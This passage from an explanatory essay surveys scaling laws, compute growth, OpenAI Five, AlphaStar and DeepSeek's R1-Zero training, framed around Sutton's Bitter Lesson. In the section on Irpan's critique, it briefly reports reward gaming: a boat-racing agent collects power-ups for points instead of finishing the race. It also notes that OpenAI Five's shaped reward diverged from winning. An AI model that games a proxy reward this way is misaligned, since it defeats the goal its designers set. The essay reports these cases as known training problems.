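On a chart with logarithmic axes this is a straight line with slope $\beta$. Theory had mostly predicted slopes of −0.5 or −1, but the measured slopes were between −0.07 and −0.35. Halving the error takes four times as much data at a slope of −0.5, but about 225 times as much at the slope of about −0.128 measured for translation.

The line flattens at both ends. With very little data, a network does no better than guessing, and with a lot of data, some error remains that more data cannot remove.

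Among the networks that Hestness and colleagues compared, better designs moved the line down but did not make it steeper, so they kept their advantage as the data grew. This matters to the dispute about Sutton's argument, which depends on whether built-in knowledge reduces the gain from each doubling. The comparison included only neural networks, so it does not show that hand-written rules would also keep an advantage.

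Hestness and colleagues could not explain where the slopes came from. *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) relates the slope for language models to two properties of language, which would explain why redesigning the network changes the slope so little. The same paper cites work by Sorscher and others, who beat the power law by choosing training examples carefully. If that holds for large models, human judgment about data could make models improve faster with scale as well as giving them a better starting point.

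### From GPT-1 to GPT-4

OpenAI trained a series of transformers, called GPT for "generative pre-trained transformer", to predict the next token in text. This first stage of training is called pretraining, and a model that has gone through only this stage is a base model.

GPT-1 (2018) had 117 million parameters and learned from about 7,000 unpublished books. OpenAI had to train it further on labeled examples of each task to make it answer questions or classify sentences. GPT-2 (2019) had 1.5 billion parameters and could attempt some tasks with no further training. GPT-3 (2020) had 175 billion, and a user could teach it a new task by putting a few examples in the prompt. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 without disclosing its size or training compute.

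The method changed little over these years, while the number of parameters grew about 1,500-fold between GPT-1 and GPT-3. Nobody at OpenAI wrote rules of grammar or translation for any of the models. OpenAI also trained GPT-4 and the versions of GPT-3 behind ChatGPT in a second stage, using people's ratings of answers, but most of these models' abilities came from the first stage.

People did contribute knowledge through the text, all of which they had written and some of which OpenAI selected for training. For GPT-2, OpenAI used web pages that users of the discussion site Reddit had linked to, if the link had received at least three "karma", or net approving votes. This selection relied on many users' judgments of quality, although they did not know they were providing them for this purpose.

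### Pretraining loss and the first scaling laws

Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text. At each position the model gives a probability to every possible next token, and the loss is the average of the negative logarithms of the probabilities it gave to the tokens that actually came next:

$$L = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \ln p(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

If the next word is "Paris" and the model gave it a probability of 90%, that word adds 0.11 to the sum. At 10% it would add 2.30. Researchers often report perplexity instead, which is $e^L$. A loss of 2 is a perplexity of 7.4, which means the model's predictions are on average as uncertain as a choice among 7.4 equally likely tokens. Losses can be compared only if they are measured on the same test text, split into tokens in the same way.

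Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, measured how this loss depends on scale. At OpenAI they trained transformers with up to 1.5 billion parameters on up to 23 billion tokens and fitted one power law for each resource, assuming that the other resources were plentiful:

$$L(N) = \left(\frac{8.8\times10^{13}}{N}\right)^{0.076} \quad L(D) = \left(\frac{5.4\times10^{13}}{D}\right)^{0.095} \quad L(C) = \left(\frac{3.1\times10^{8}}{C}\right)^{0.050}$$

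$N$ is the number of parameters, excluding those that only encode the vocabulary and positions. $D$ is the number of training tokens, and $C$ is compute in petaflop/s-days, each of which is $8.64\times10^{19}$ FLOPs. Doubling the parameters lowers the loss by 5%, and using ten times as much compute lowers it by 11%. Halving the loss would take about a million times as much compute.

The shape of the network hardly mattered. A network with 6 very wide layers came within 3% of the loss of a similar-sized one with 48 narrower layers. As loss on the training text fell, loss on other kinds of text fell too, remaining higher by a roughly constant amount. Choices that had occupied network designers for years thus made less difference than adding parameters. This is some of the best evidence for Sutton's advice, though it covers only one family of networks.

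Kaplan and colleagues also worked out how to divide additional compute between model size and data. Their fits implied that the best model size grows as $C^{0.73}$ and the amount of data as only $C^{0.27}$, so a laboratory with ten times the compute should make its model more than five times larger but less than double its data. Developers followed this guidance for the next two years, mostly building larger models and training each on around 300 billion tokens.

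### Chinchilla and the correction of its formula

In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind found that this advice was wrong. They trained more than 400 models, with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters, and concluded that model size and the amount of training data should grow at the same rate.

Hoffmann and colleagues trace their disagreement with Kaplan and colleagues partly to how the earlier models were trained. Training begins with large adjustments to a network's parameters, which then shrink on a schedule. Kaplan and colleagues gave every model the same long schedule and used readings taken along the way to stand for shorter runs. These readings came before the small final adjustments that improve a network, so they made training on less data look worse than it was. Most of the models in the earlier study were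 also much smaller than those in the later one.

One of the three methods that Hoffmann and colleagues used was to fit a formula for the loss:

$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} = 1.69 + \frac{406.4}{N^{0.34}} + \frac{410.7}{D^{0.28}}$$

$E$ is the loss that would remain with an unlimited model and unlimited data, because text is partly unpredictable. The second term is the penalty for a finite model, and the third is the penalty for finite data. Training takes about $6ND$ FLOPs. For each token, making a prediction takes one multiplication and one addition per parameter, and computing the adjustments afterward takes about four more operations per parameter. With a fixed compute budget, a model with more parameters must therefore train on fewer tokens.

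To test their result, Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla with about the same compute as DeepMind's earlier model Gopher, but with a quarter of the parameters and more than four times the data.

| | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 280 billion | 70 billion |
| Training tokens | 300 billion | 1.4 trillion |
| Compute, as $6ND$ | $5.0\times10^{23}$ | $5.9\times10^{23}$ |
| Penalty for model size | 0.052 | 0.083 |
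| Penalty for data | 0.251 | 0.163 |
| Predicted loss | 1.99 | 1.94 |

Gopher's penalty for limited data is almost five times its penalty for limited size, so a smaller model trained on more text would have used the same compute better. The predicted losses of Gopher and Chinchilla differ by less than 3%, but Chinchilla was clearly more capable. On MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, Chinchilla scored 67.6%, Gopher 60.0% and GPT-3 43.9%. Professional forecasters had expected the best model to reach only 63.4% by June 2023, more than a year later. Chinchilla also beat Gopher on 58 of 62 tasks from BIG-bench, another test collection.

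The conclusion survived, but the fitted formula did not. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed 240 of the training runs from the colors of dots in a published chart and fitted the formula again. They got

$$L(N,D) = 1.82 + \frac{482.0}{N^{0.348}} + \frac{2085.4}{D^{0.366}}$$

which predicts 2.00 for Gopher and 1.97 for Chinchilla. The fitting program of Hoffmann and colleagues had stopped too early, because it averaged the errors where it should have added them up, and the published exponent for data was rounded too coarsely. The reported margins of error were so narrow that they would have required about 600,000 training runs. The old constants also implied that a model of Chinchilla's scale should get about 70 tokens per parameter. The new ones imply about 20, which is what Chinchilla had and what DeepMind's two other methods recommended. *Automated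 High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures* (2026) repeated the exercise with a different extraction method and also found that equal scaling holds, with a margin of error more than forty times the published one.

Chinchilla improved on Gopher without additional compute because researchers understood the training process better. A defender of Sutton can fairly answer that this discovery was about how to use compute, not about language. It also depended on hundreds of training runs that few organizations could have afforded.

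### How fast compute grew

OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018) counted the compute used in the largest training runs since 2012, from the image recognition network AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero. That compute had grown more than 300,000-fold, doubling every 3.4 months. Doubling every two years would have increased it about sevenfold. OpenAI attributed most of the growth to researchers who kept finding ways to use more chips in parallel and were willing to pay for them. An appendix listed the original transformer among important results that had used little compute.

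The pace did not last. GPT-3, the largest run of 2020, used only about 1.5 times the compute of AlphaGo Zero three years earlier. Growth then resumed at a somewhat slower rate than before. Most of the rates below come from *Trends in AI*, by the research group Epoch AI, updated in November 2026. The figure for the length of training runs comes from the group's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits*.

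| Quantity | Growth per year |
|---|---|
| Compute to train leading language models, since 2020 | 5× |
| Cost of training them | 3.5× |
| Total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter, since 2024 | 2.5× |
| AI chip performance per dollar, since 2023 | 1.49× |
| Length of training runs | 1.4× |

xAI's training run for Grok 4 was the largest that Epoch AI knew of in mid-2026. It used about $5\times10^{26}$ FLOPs, around 1,600 times as many as GPT-3's.

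Most of this growth has come from bigger clusters, the groups of connected chips that train a single model, according to Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models*. The largest known AI data center, Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, has the computing capacity of 1.5 million H100s, the Nvidia chip that was standard in 2023. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that the capacity of the largest known site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. The largest sites are approaching a gigawatt of power, enough for roughly a million American homes, and a site of that size takes about two years to build.

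The falling price of computation, on which Sutton's argument rests, explains only part of this growth. Performance per dollar rose 1.49-fold a year and spending on each run rose 3.5-fold, which multiply to almost exactly the fivefold yearly growth in compute. On a logarithmic scale, cheaper chips account for about a quarter of that growth and larger budgets for the rest. If spending on each run had stayed constant, compute would have grown about 11-fold in six years instead of about 10,000-fold.

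Outsiders have to estimate most of these figures, and their estimates can be too high. In December 2026 Sam McCandlish, by then chief architect at Anthropic, wrote that people tend to overestimate how much computing power the company uses. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, reports him as saying that most Claude models released that year had taken less than $10^{26}$ FLOPs each to train, including some that advanced the state of the art. At least one leading company was therefore making progress with much smaller training runs than Grok 4's.

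### Scale as a business plan and a basis for forecasts

Scaling laws made very expensive experiments easier to justify. A laboratory can train a series of small models, fit a curve to their losses, and use it to predict the loss of a far larger model before paying to train it. OpenAI did this for GPT-4 and predicted its final loss accurately from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the compute. Jones had similarly extrapolated from small Hex boards to large ones, but in much cheaper experiments.

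In 2018 OpenAI believed the largest training runs used hardware worth less than ten million dollars. It also noted that companies already used more compute to run their models than to train them, so companies could afford far larger training runs if the models earned enough. They did go on to pay for far larger runs, and by May 2026 Epoch AI was describing worldwide capital spending on AI as close to $1 trillion a year.

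OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI used only 20% to 30% of the world's AI compute in 2025, so they could expand their compute faster than the chip industry grew by taking a larger share. Once they hold most of it, their growth depends on how fast the industry produces chips. Epoch AI thinks that keeping up the pace after that would require dramatic economic changes, given what companies already spend.

A business also has to run its models, which changes what size is best. Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter gives the lowest loss for a given amount of training compute, but a smaller model costs less to run. Companies with many customers therefore have reason to train a smaller model on far more than 20 tokens per parameter. This is the same trade-off that Jones measured between training and search.

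Forecasters began to use compute as a measure of AI progress. Carey (2018), in *Interpreting AI compute trends*, asked how long compute could keep growing at the rate OpenAI had measured. One of Carey's milestones, as *On AI and Compute* summarizes it, was a project that used as much compute as running a human brain for 18 years. Such a system might match an 18-year-old if its algorithms were as good as the brain's. The comparison depends mainly on that assumption, and estimates of the brain's computing power also vary enormously. Scaling laws are a firmer basis for forecasts, but they predict loss, and nobody has an equally reliable formula for the loss at which a model will be able to do a particular job.

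### The slowdown after GPT-4

In December 2024, Understanding AI's *It's the end of pretraining as we know it* reported that for about a year the leading laboratories had been releasing smaller models that were surprisingly good, but no large ones that were dramatically better. When GPT-4 appeared, many people had expected OpenAI to follow it within a couple of years with a much larger and far more capable model. Anthropic had promised Claude 3.5 Opus by the end of the year and then removed the date from its website. Google had released no new large model since Gemini 1.0 Ultra a year before.

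Bloomberg and The Information reported that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had all been disappointed by large training runs. OpenAI's new model, known internally as Orion, improved on its predecessors, but by far less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. The research firm SemiAnalysis disputed this account. It said that Claude 3.5 Opus had performed well and in line with its scale, and that Anthropic had kept it in-house to generate training data for the smaller Claude 3.5 Sonnet and to judge Sonnet's answers.

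Understanding AI wrote that both accounts could be true, and its reasoning is convincing. OpenAI had just started charging $200 a month for its best service, so it knew some customers would pay a lot for a better model. A laboratory with a much better model would probably have sold it at a high price. OpenAI released Orion in February 2025 as GPT-4.5, which it had trained across several clusters. It was the company's largest model so far and was expensive to use. OpenAI stopped offering it to software developers less than five months later.

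The explanation that attracted the most attention was a shortage of text. If model size and data grow together, both rise with the square root of compute, so a fivefold increase in compute each year requires about 2.2 times as much text. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated that a model with a trillion parameters needs 21 trillion tokens, and one with ten trillion needs 216 trillion. People write new text much more slowly than that. *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022) estimates that on current trends, at some point between 2026 and 2032, models will be trained on about as much public human text as exists. This would happen slightly earlier if companies train small models for longer than is optimal.

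Sutskever changed his mind about the supply of training data in less than two years. In March 2023, while he was chief scientist at OpenAI, he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that "the data situation is still quite good". In December 2024, after leaving the company, he said at NeurIPS, a large AI research conference, that pretraining as people knew it would unquestionably end, because compute was still growing but there is only one internet. He had done so much to make scaling the industry's strategy that his remark persuaded many people the strategy had reached its end.

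Villalobos and colleagues were more hopeful. They suggest that models can generate data for other models, that learning from fields with plenty of data can carry over to fields with little, and that better methods can let models learn more from each token. Laboratories did use models to produce training data, as SemiAnalysis described. They also used reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, and let models use more compute on each answer. Epoch AI's index of capabilities, which combines many benchmarks, has risen by 14 points a year since the first of these reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without such training.

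Pretraining has continued to improve, contrary to the claim that it had run out. In November 2026 OpenAI published the pretraining losses of its models since GPT-3.5. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, find that the loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, takes the figures as the first confirmation from inside a closed laboratory that pretraining has not reached a plateau. The figures cover only OpenAI's models and a single test set of the company's own code. They also help explain the disappointment of 2024, since progress from 2022 to 2025 was slow by comparison.

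Pretraining is again central to how the leading laboratories describe their work. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist Pachocki (2026) argues that the many other techniques in modern AI mostly harness intelligence that comes from learning to predict a very large body of data. Anthropic's figures are consistent with this, and 机器之心 reports that an unreleased Anthropic model from November 2026 reached a markedly lower loss than the company's earlier models.

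## Dota 2 and StarCraft II

While OpenAI was training its first GPT models to predict text, it was also scaling up reinforcement learning without a language model. Its system, OpenAI Five, played Dota 2, a video game for two teams of five. DeepMind built a similar system, AlphaStar, for the strategy game StarCraft II. OpenAI Five beat the Dota 2 world champions on April 13, 2019, a month after Sutton posted his essay, and AlphaStar reached the top league of StarCraft II players later that year.

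In Dota 2 each player controls one hero, and a team wins by destroying a building called the Ancient in the other team's base. In StarCraft II a single player gathers resources, builds a base and commands an army. Both games hide whatever a player's own units cannot see. Dota 2's rules take up hundreds of thousands of lines of code, so a tree search like AlphaZero's would be very hard to run. OpenAI Five searched ahead only when picking its heroes before a match, and AlphaStar did not search ahead at all. These games therefore test learning almost without search, the other of Sutton's two general methods.

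### Why learning from nothing is hard

Suppose a task pays a reward only if the agent makes twenty correct choices in a row, each from four options. An untrained agent picks at random, so its chance of success is

$$\left(\frac{1}{4}\right)^{20} = \frac{1}{1{,}099{,}511{,}627{,}776}$$

or about one in 1.1 trillion. At the speed of AlphaZero's chess training, 1,350 games a second, the first success would take 26 years on average. Every attempt before then earns zero, which gives the algorithm nothing to reinforce. Ten more choices would make success a million times rarer, so faster computers are little help with longer tasks.

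One remedy is reward shaping, which adds rewards for progress along the way. If each correct choice earned a point immediately, the agent would need about four guesses per choice, or 80 in all. Another remedy is to train the agent to imitate people first. An agent that has learned to choose correctly 80% of the time gets all twenty choices right about once in 87 attempts, and reinforcement learning can build on those successes. OpenAI relied mainly on shaping and DeepMind on imitation.

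Real games are easier to learn than this example because many different sequences of actions win, and in self-play one side nearly always does. The harder problem is credit assignment, or working out which actions led to the result. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman et al., 2019) reports about 20,000 actions in a 45-minute game, compared with about 150 moves in a game of Go. If the only reward comes at the end, a win makes all of the winner's actions more likely, including the blunders. These errors cancel out only over a great many games.

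The discount $\gamma$, which makes later rewards count for less, adds to the difficulty. Berner and colleagues express it as a time horizon,

$$H = \frac{T}{1-\gamma}$$

where $T$ is the 0.133 seconds between actions. With a horizon of 180 seconds, a win 45 minutes away counts for about three ten-millionths of its full value. With a horizon of twelve minutes it counts for about 2%. When the researchers took a skilled agent trained at 180 seconds and continued its training with horizons of six to twelve minutes, it won more often. The algorithm could therefore learn from fairly distant rewards, at least once the agent already played well.

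Exploration is a further problem, because an agent learns only from what it tries. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals et al., 2019) gives the example of an agent that has learned to fight with ground units. If it builds aircraft, it will use them badly at first and lose more games. Training then makes it less likely to build aircraft, long before it has learned to use them well.

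### OpenAI Five

OpenAI used proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard algorithm it had published in 2017. PPO limits how far a single update can change the policy, so a few lucky games have little effect on it. Five copies of one network with 159 million parameters controlled the five heroes. The network played 80% of its training games against its current version and the rest against older versions, so that it would not forget how to beat earlier strategies.

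The run lasted from June 30, 2018, to April 22, 2019, and included 180 days of training. Each batch held between one and three million timesteps, and the system used up to 1,536 GPUs to update the network. By the championship match, those updates had taken 770 petaflop/s-days, or about $6.7\times10^{22}$ FLOPs, roughly a fifth of the compute later used to train GPT-3. The updates made up about 30% of the cost, since OpenAI also paid for running the games and choosing the actions. OpenAI estimates that the system played for the equivalent of about 45,000 years.

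In August 2018 OpenAI Five lost both of its games at The International, Dota 2's main championship. The following April it beat OG, the reigning champions, two games to none. OpenAI attributes the improvement to eight times as much training compute. The team had not expected scale to matter so much, writing in a 2018 post quoted in NVIDIA's *AI Learns to Play Dota 2 with Human Precision* that long-term planning had emerged "without fundamental advances, contrary to our own expectations".

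OpenAI then let the public play against the system for four days. The system won 99.4% of the 7,257 games, or 99% excluding the 3,140 it won because opponents abandoned the game. Twenty-nine teams beat it a total of 42 times.

All these games used a reduced version of Dota 2, with 17 of its 117 heroes and without the items that let a player control several units at once. In 2018 a strong amateur player commented on *OpenAI releases functional Dota 5v5 bot* that the restrictions seemed to remove much of the game's long-term planning, such as choosing heroes and items to suit the opponent. By the match against OG, the system chose its heroes but still bought items from a fixed list. The limit on heroes may have mattered less than it seems. In a small test, training with 80 heroes slowed early progress by only about 20%.

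### What people supplied

OpenAI Five received about 16,000 numbers from the game software at every step, such as the position and health of each visible unit, so it did not have to learn to read the screen. Hand-written scripts decided which items to buy, which abilities to improve and how to use the courier that carries items to the heroes. Berner and colleagues believe the system would eventually have played better without these scripts, but it became superhuman while still using them.

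Team members who knew the game also wrote the reward function. A win was worth 5 points to each hero, destroying a barracks 6, dying −1, and each unit of gold 0.006. Heroes grow much stronger during a game and so collect more of these rewards toward the end. To stop the late game from dominating training, the designers shrank every reward except the one for winning by 40% for each ten minutes played. They also decided how far teammates should share rewards:

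$$r_i = (1-\tau)\rho_i + \tau\bar{\rho}$$

Here $\rho_i$ is the reward hero $i$ earned, $\bar{\rho}$ is the team's average, and $\tau$ is a setting called team spirit. At $\tau = 0$ each hero keeps its own reward, which gives clearer feedback early in training. At $\tau = 1$ the heroes share all rewards equally, which is closer to the aim of winning as a team.

In a small experiment, an agent whose only reward came from winning or losing learned far more slowly than one trained with the shaped reward, but it still reached 155 on OpenAI's skill scale. A hand-written bot scored about 105, and the version that beat OG scored 254. Self-play without shaping was therefore enough to surpass the hand-written bot, but nobody knows how strong the agent would have become with the full training budget.

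Shaping also had a drawback, because the shaped reward did not quite match the goal of winning. While debugging, a team member found that setting 128 of the network's parameters to zero made it win about 55% of games against the unmodified version. Training had missed this improvement, probably because the change left the shaped reward almost the same. Other human additions turned out to be unnecessary. For example, the designers had penalized heroes for leaving their assigned part of the map, to stop all five from crowding together, but a later test showed little benefit from this.

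The game kept changing as its publisher released updates and OpenAI added features. Retraining from scratch each time would have been too expensive, so the researchers modified the trained network instead, which they called surgery. To enlarge a layer, for example, they added units with their outgoing connections set to zero. The larger network played exactly as before and could learn to use the new units with further training. The researchers performed surgery more than twenty times in ten months.

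Afterward OpenAI trained a second agent, Rerun, from scratch on the final version of the game and training code. Training took two months and 150 petaflop/s-days, about a fifth of the compute used for OpenAI Five, and Rerun won over 98% of its games against OpenAI Five. Ten months of human work on the training setup had therefore made it possible to train a better player with much less compute. Rerun kept the shaped reward and the scripts, so its success doesn't show whether the system could work without them.

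### AlphaStar and its human replays

DeepMind first trained AlphaStar to predict human actions in 971,000 recorded games from the top 22% of StarCraft II players, much as a language model learns to predict the next token. This agent was better than 84% of ranked players before it had done any reinforcement learning.

In the next stage, Vinyals and colleagues rewarded the agent with 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, with no discount. Human data still guided it in two ways. They penalized the agent whenever its action probabilities moved away from those of the imitation agent. In some games, they also gave it a bonus for following a strategy taken from a human game, including the order of the first twenty buildings and units. The bonus kept an agent practicing with aircraft when it would otherwise have given up on them.

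Self-play can go in circles in StarCraft II, where strategy A may beat B, B beat C, and C beat A. DeepMind's answer was a league that kept frozen copies of past agents as opponents. Its main agents met the opponents they found hardest most often. Agent $A$ played opponent $B$ with a probability proportional to

$$\bigl(1 - P[A \text{ beats } B]\bigr)^{p}$$

where $p$ sets how strongly the league favors hard opponents. With $p = 2$, an opponent that $A$ beats half the time comes up 25 times as often as one it beats 90% of the time. DeepMind also trained "exploiters", some to find weaknesses in the current main agents and others to find strategies that beat the whole league. The main agents then learned to defend against them. Twelve agents trained for 44 days on 32 TPUs each, and the league grew to almost 900 players.

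The final agents played anonymously on StarCraft II's official online service, with limits on how fast they could act and how much of the map they could see. They reached Grandmaster level, the top league, with all three of the game's races, and ranked above 99.8% of active players. DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019) calls the system the first AI to reach the top league of a popular esport without any restrictions on the game. But few opponents could have played it often enough to study it, and Vinyals and colleagues note that these games do not measure how easily people could exploit it through repeated play.

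They also tested how much the human data contributed, using one map, one pairing of races and a smaller league. In the ratings below, a bot that does nothing scores 0, the game's "very easy" bot scores 418 and its "elite" bot scores 603.

| Use of human data | Rating |
|---|---|
| None | 149 |
| Imitation without reinforcement learning | 936 |
| Reinforcement learning that starts from imitation | 1,020 |
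| The same, with a penalty for moving away from imitation | 1,400 |
| The same, with human strategies to follow as well | 1,540 |

In StarCraft II, reinforcement learning without human data produced an agent weaker than the game's very easy bot. When reinforcement learning started from an agent trained to imitate humans, but used no human data after that, it raised the agent's rating by only 84 Elo points. The large gains came when human data also guided exploration throughout training. In Go, by contrast, AlphaGo Zero had become stronger than its predecessor without any human games.

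Each of these tests ran for only 10 billion steps, whereas each agent in the full league processed roughly 190 billion, judging by the speeds DeepMind reports. The tests show that human data was necessary in runs of that length. A much longer run might have succeeded without it, but Vinyals and colleagues do not report one.

### Irpan's critique and the evidence on transfer

Alex Irpan, a robotics researcher at Google, had described many of these difficulties before either system existed in its final form. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Doesn't Work Yet*, Irpan (2018) wrote that he told people no when they asked whether reinforcement learning could solve their problem, and that he thought he was right at least 70% of the time. One of the best Atari programs of the day needed 83 hours of play to match human scores in a typical game, though most people pick one up in minutes. Rewards were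 hard to write. In a boat-racing game, an agent could score more by collecting power-ups than by finishing the race. Results also depended on luck. When Irpan trained an agent ten times to balance a simulated pendulum, changing only the random numbers at the start, three runs failed.

Irpan's explanation is central to the dispute over Sutton's essay. An algorithm that assumes nothing about its task can work on any task, but it needs an enormous amount of experience to learn things that a programmer could have built in. The Gradient's *Reinforcement learning’s foundational flaw* compares this to learning a board game from someone who tells you which moves are valid but never explains the goal or the scoring.

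Irpan also complained that trained agents fail when their surroundings change even slightly. Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues tested this in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (2019) with Procgen, a set of 16 simple video games whose levels a program generates at random. They used PPO, the algorithm that trained OpenAI Five, to train agents on 100 to 100,000 levels of a game, then tested them on new levels. In almost every game, agents trained on few levels did much worse on new levels than on the ones they had trained on, and closing the gap took as many as 10,000 training levels.

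In another experiment, the agents always played the same levels in the same order, roughly as they do in Atari games. They became competent at the first several levels and seemed to be making progress. Randomizing the order showed that they had learned almost nothing general about the game.

But larger networks learned faster and also did better on unseen levels, so scale helped with transfer once the training was varied enough. This transfer was only between levels of a single game. Moving to a different game is a much bigger step, and OpenAI Five could not have played one because its inputs and actions were specific to Dota 2.

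Two years after Irpan's essay, Chen Tessler argued in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Works* that researchers had since tackled most of these problems, with methods that needed less experience, learned rewards from people's preferences and coped with unfamiliar settings. The two game systems only partly support his argument. They showed that reinforcement learning could handle much longer and messier games than Go, but did so under the conditions Irpan had listed as favorable, such as nearly unlimited simulated play, self-play and frequent rewards. OpenAI Five also still used experience very inefficiently. Using each piece of game data two or three times, instead of once, could halve the speed of learning.

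### What the compute bought

OpenAI Five is good evidence for the weak reading of Sutton's essay, that methods which scale with compute eventually perform best. Its algorithm was standard, and an eightfold increase in compute turned a system that lost to professionals into one that beat the world champions. Human knowledge in the reward and the scripts did not stop it from improving, and Rerun was still improving when OpenAI stopped training it.

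However, more compute did not always speed up learning proportionally. Early in training, a batch eight times larger made learning only about 2.5 times faster, though the researchers suspected that the benefit grew later. To master another game, a team would also have had to build a new interface, find new rewards or human recordings, and repeat the training. Pretraining has a large advantage here because one run produces a model that people can use for many tasks.

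Human design helped in both games, which counts against the strong reading of the Bitter Lesson, that such design is wasted effort. AlphaStar needed human data at every budget DeepMind tested, and people's work on OpenAI Five's training setup cut the compute required to a fifth. Some of that design, such as a reward for destroying barracks, is useful only in games with barracks, but DeepMind's league could work for other competitive games.

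Irpan had hoped that better starting knowledge would make reinforcement learning practical, and suggested using reinforcement learning only to refine a system that had first learned in some other way. AlphaStar did this, learning first from recordings of StarCraft II games. More recent game-playing agents start from models trained on far broader data. Gwern Branwen's reading list, *‘RL scaling’ directory*, includes two examples from 2025. One is DeepMind's SIMA 2, a general agent for many virtual worlds that builds on Google's language model Gemini. The other is Gemini 3 Pro, which Zhang describes finishing the role-playing game Pokémon Crystal, something Gemini 2.5 Pro had not managed. A model trained on text about games is much more likely to try something sensible before it has earned any reward.

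## Reasoning models trained on checkable answers

Software can check results in mathematics and programming, as it can in board games. It compares an answer with the known one or runs code against a set of tests. Researchers call a reward from such a check a verifiable reward. A reasoning model is a language model that has learned, through reinforcement learning with such rewards, to work through a problem at length before it answers.

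OpenAI announced the first of these models, o1, on September 12, 2024. Before answering, o1 writes a chain of thought, a long working-out in ordinary text where it can try an approach, correct mistakes and start again. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reports that o1 solved 74% of the problems on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for strong high-school students. GPT-4o, which didn't have this training, solved 12%. In programming contests, GPT-4o ranked in the 11th percentile of human competitors and o1 in the 89th. On some ordinary writing tasks, though, people did not prefer o1-preview, an early version of o1, to GPT-4o.

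OpenAI did not publish o1's training method and hid the raw chains of thought from users. *o1 a technical primer*, a post on the Alignment Forum, infers that o1 learned to search within its own text rather than use a separate search algorithm like AlphaZero's. The post calls this a new frontier of the bitter lesson, because using more compute while answering now improves decisions. More reinforcement learning also made o1 more accurate.

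### How R1-Zero learned

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that matched o1 in mathematics, and explained how it had trained the model. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes how R1-Zero learned to reason through reinforcement learning alone, while R1, the version meant for the public, went through several other stages of training. Nature published the work later that year, and Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* quotes a researcher who says it has widely influenced the field.

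Both models started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a 671-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek had pretrained on 14.8 trillion tokens. Each step of R1-Zero's training went as follows.

1. The model received 32 questions and wrote 16 answers to each. It picked tokens at random according to its own probabilities, so the 16 answers differed.
2. A program checked each final answer and gave a reward for a correct one. The model also earned a reward for marking off its reasoning from its answer in the required format. Nothing judged the reasoning itself.
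3. The training algorithm compared each answer with the others to the same question.
4. It adjusted the model to make the better answers more likely and the worse ones less likely.

The algorithm is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), and the comparison in step 3 produces a number called the advantage. For an answer with reward $r_i$ in a group of $G$ answers, it is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

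where std is the standard deviation, a measure of how much the rewards vary. Suppose the model writes eight answers and two are correct, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. Each correct answer gets an advantage of $0.75/0.433 = +1.73$, and each wrong one gets $-0.25/0.433 = -0.58$. If only one of the eight were correct, it would get +2.65 and the others −0.38, so a rare success has a stronger effect than a common one.

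If all eight answers are wrong, or all eight are correct, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero, so the model learns nothing from the question, however much compute it used on the attempts. With groups of 16 attempts, a model that has a 1% chance of solving a problem succeeds at least once in 15% of groups, but a model with a one-in-a-million chance does so in only about one group in 62,500. The model can therefore learn only from problems that it already solves occasionally, or comes to solve after practicing on easier ones.

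The adjustment in step 4 works much as in PPO, the algorithm behind OpenAI Five. Let $\rho_i$ be the answer's probability under the adjusted model, divided by its probability when the model wrote it. Training tries to increase

$$\min\bigl(\rho_i A_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_i,\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\, A_i\bigr)$$

where clip keeps $\rho_i$ between the two limits. Once a correct answer has become $1+\varepsilon$ times as likely, making it likelier still earns nothing more in that update. GRPO also penalizes the model for drifting from a reference copy of itself. AlphaStar had a similar penalty that tied it to human play throughout training, but DeepSeek replaced its reference copy with the current model every 400 steps, so R1-Zero could move a long way from where it started.

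GRPO differs from PPO mainly because it has no value function. PPO trains a second network, usually about as large as the model, to predict the reward from a partly written answer. That prediction is hard for a chain of thought, because the model may later retract what it has written. GRPO uses the group's average as its baseline instead. In a test on mathematics problems, PPO with its usual settings did considerably worse than GRPO, but after careful tuning it did nearly as well. The main advantage of GRPO is therefore that it uses less compute and is easier to run.

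R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps, or about 5.3 million answers, compared with AlphaZero's 44 million games of chess. The run used 512 GPUs for a little over eight days. DeepSeek estimates that it cost $202,000 at GPU rental prices, not counting the base model.

### Longer answers and two failed methods

At the start of training, the model solved 15.6% of the AIME 2024 problems. By the end it solved 77.9%, or 86.7% when it wrote 16 answers to each problem and gave the most common one. On the hardest level of MATH, a set of competition problems, its accuracy rose from about 55% to 90%.

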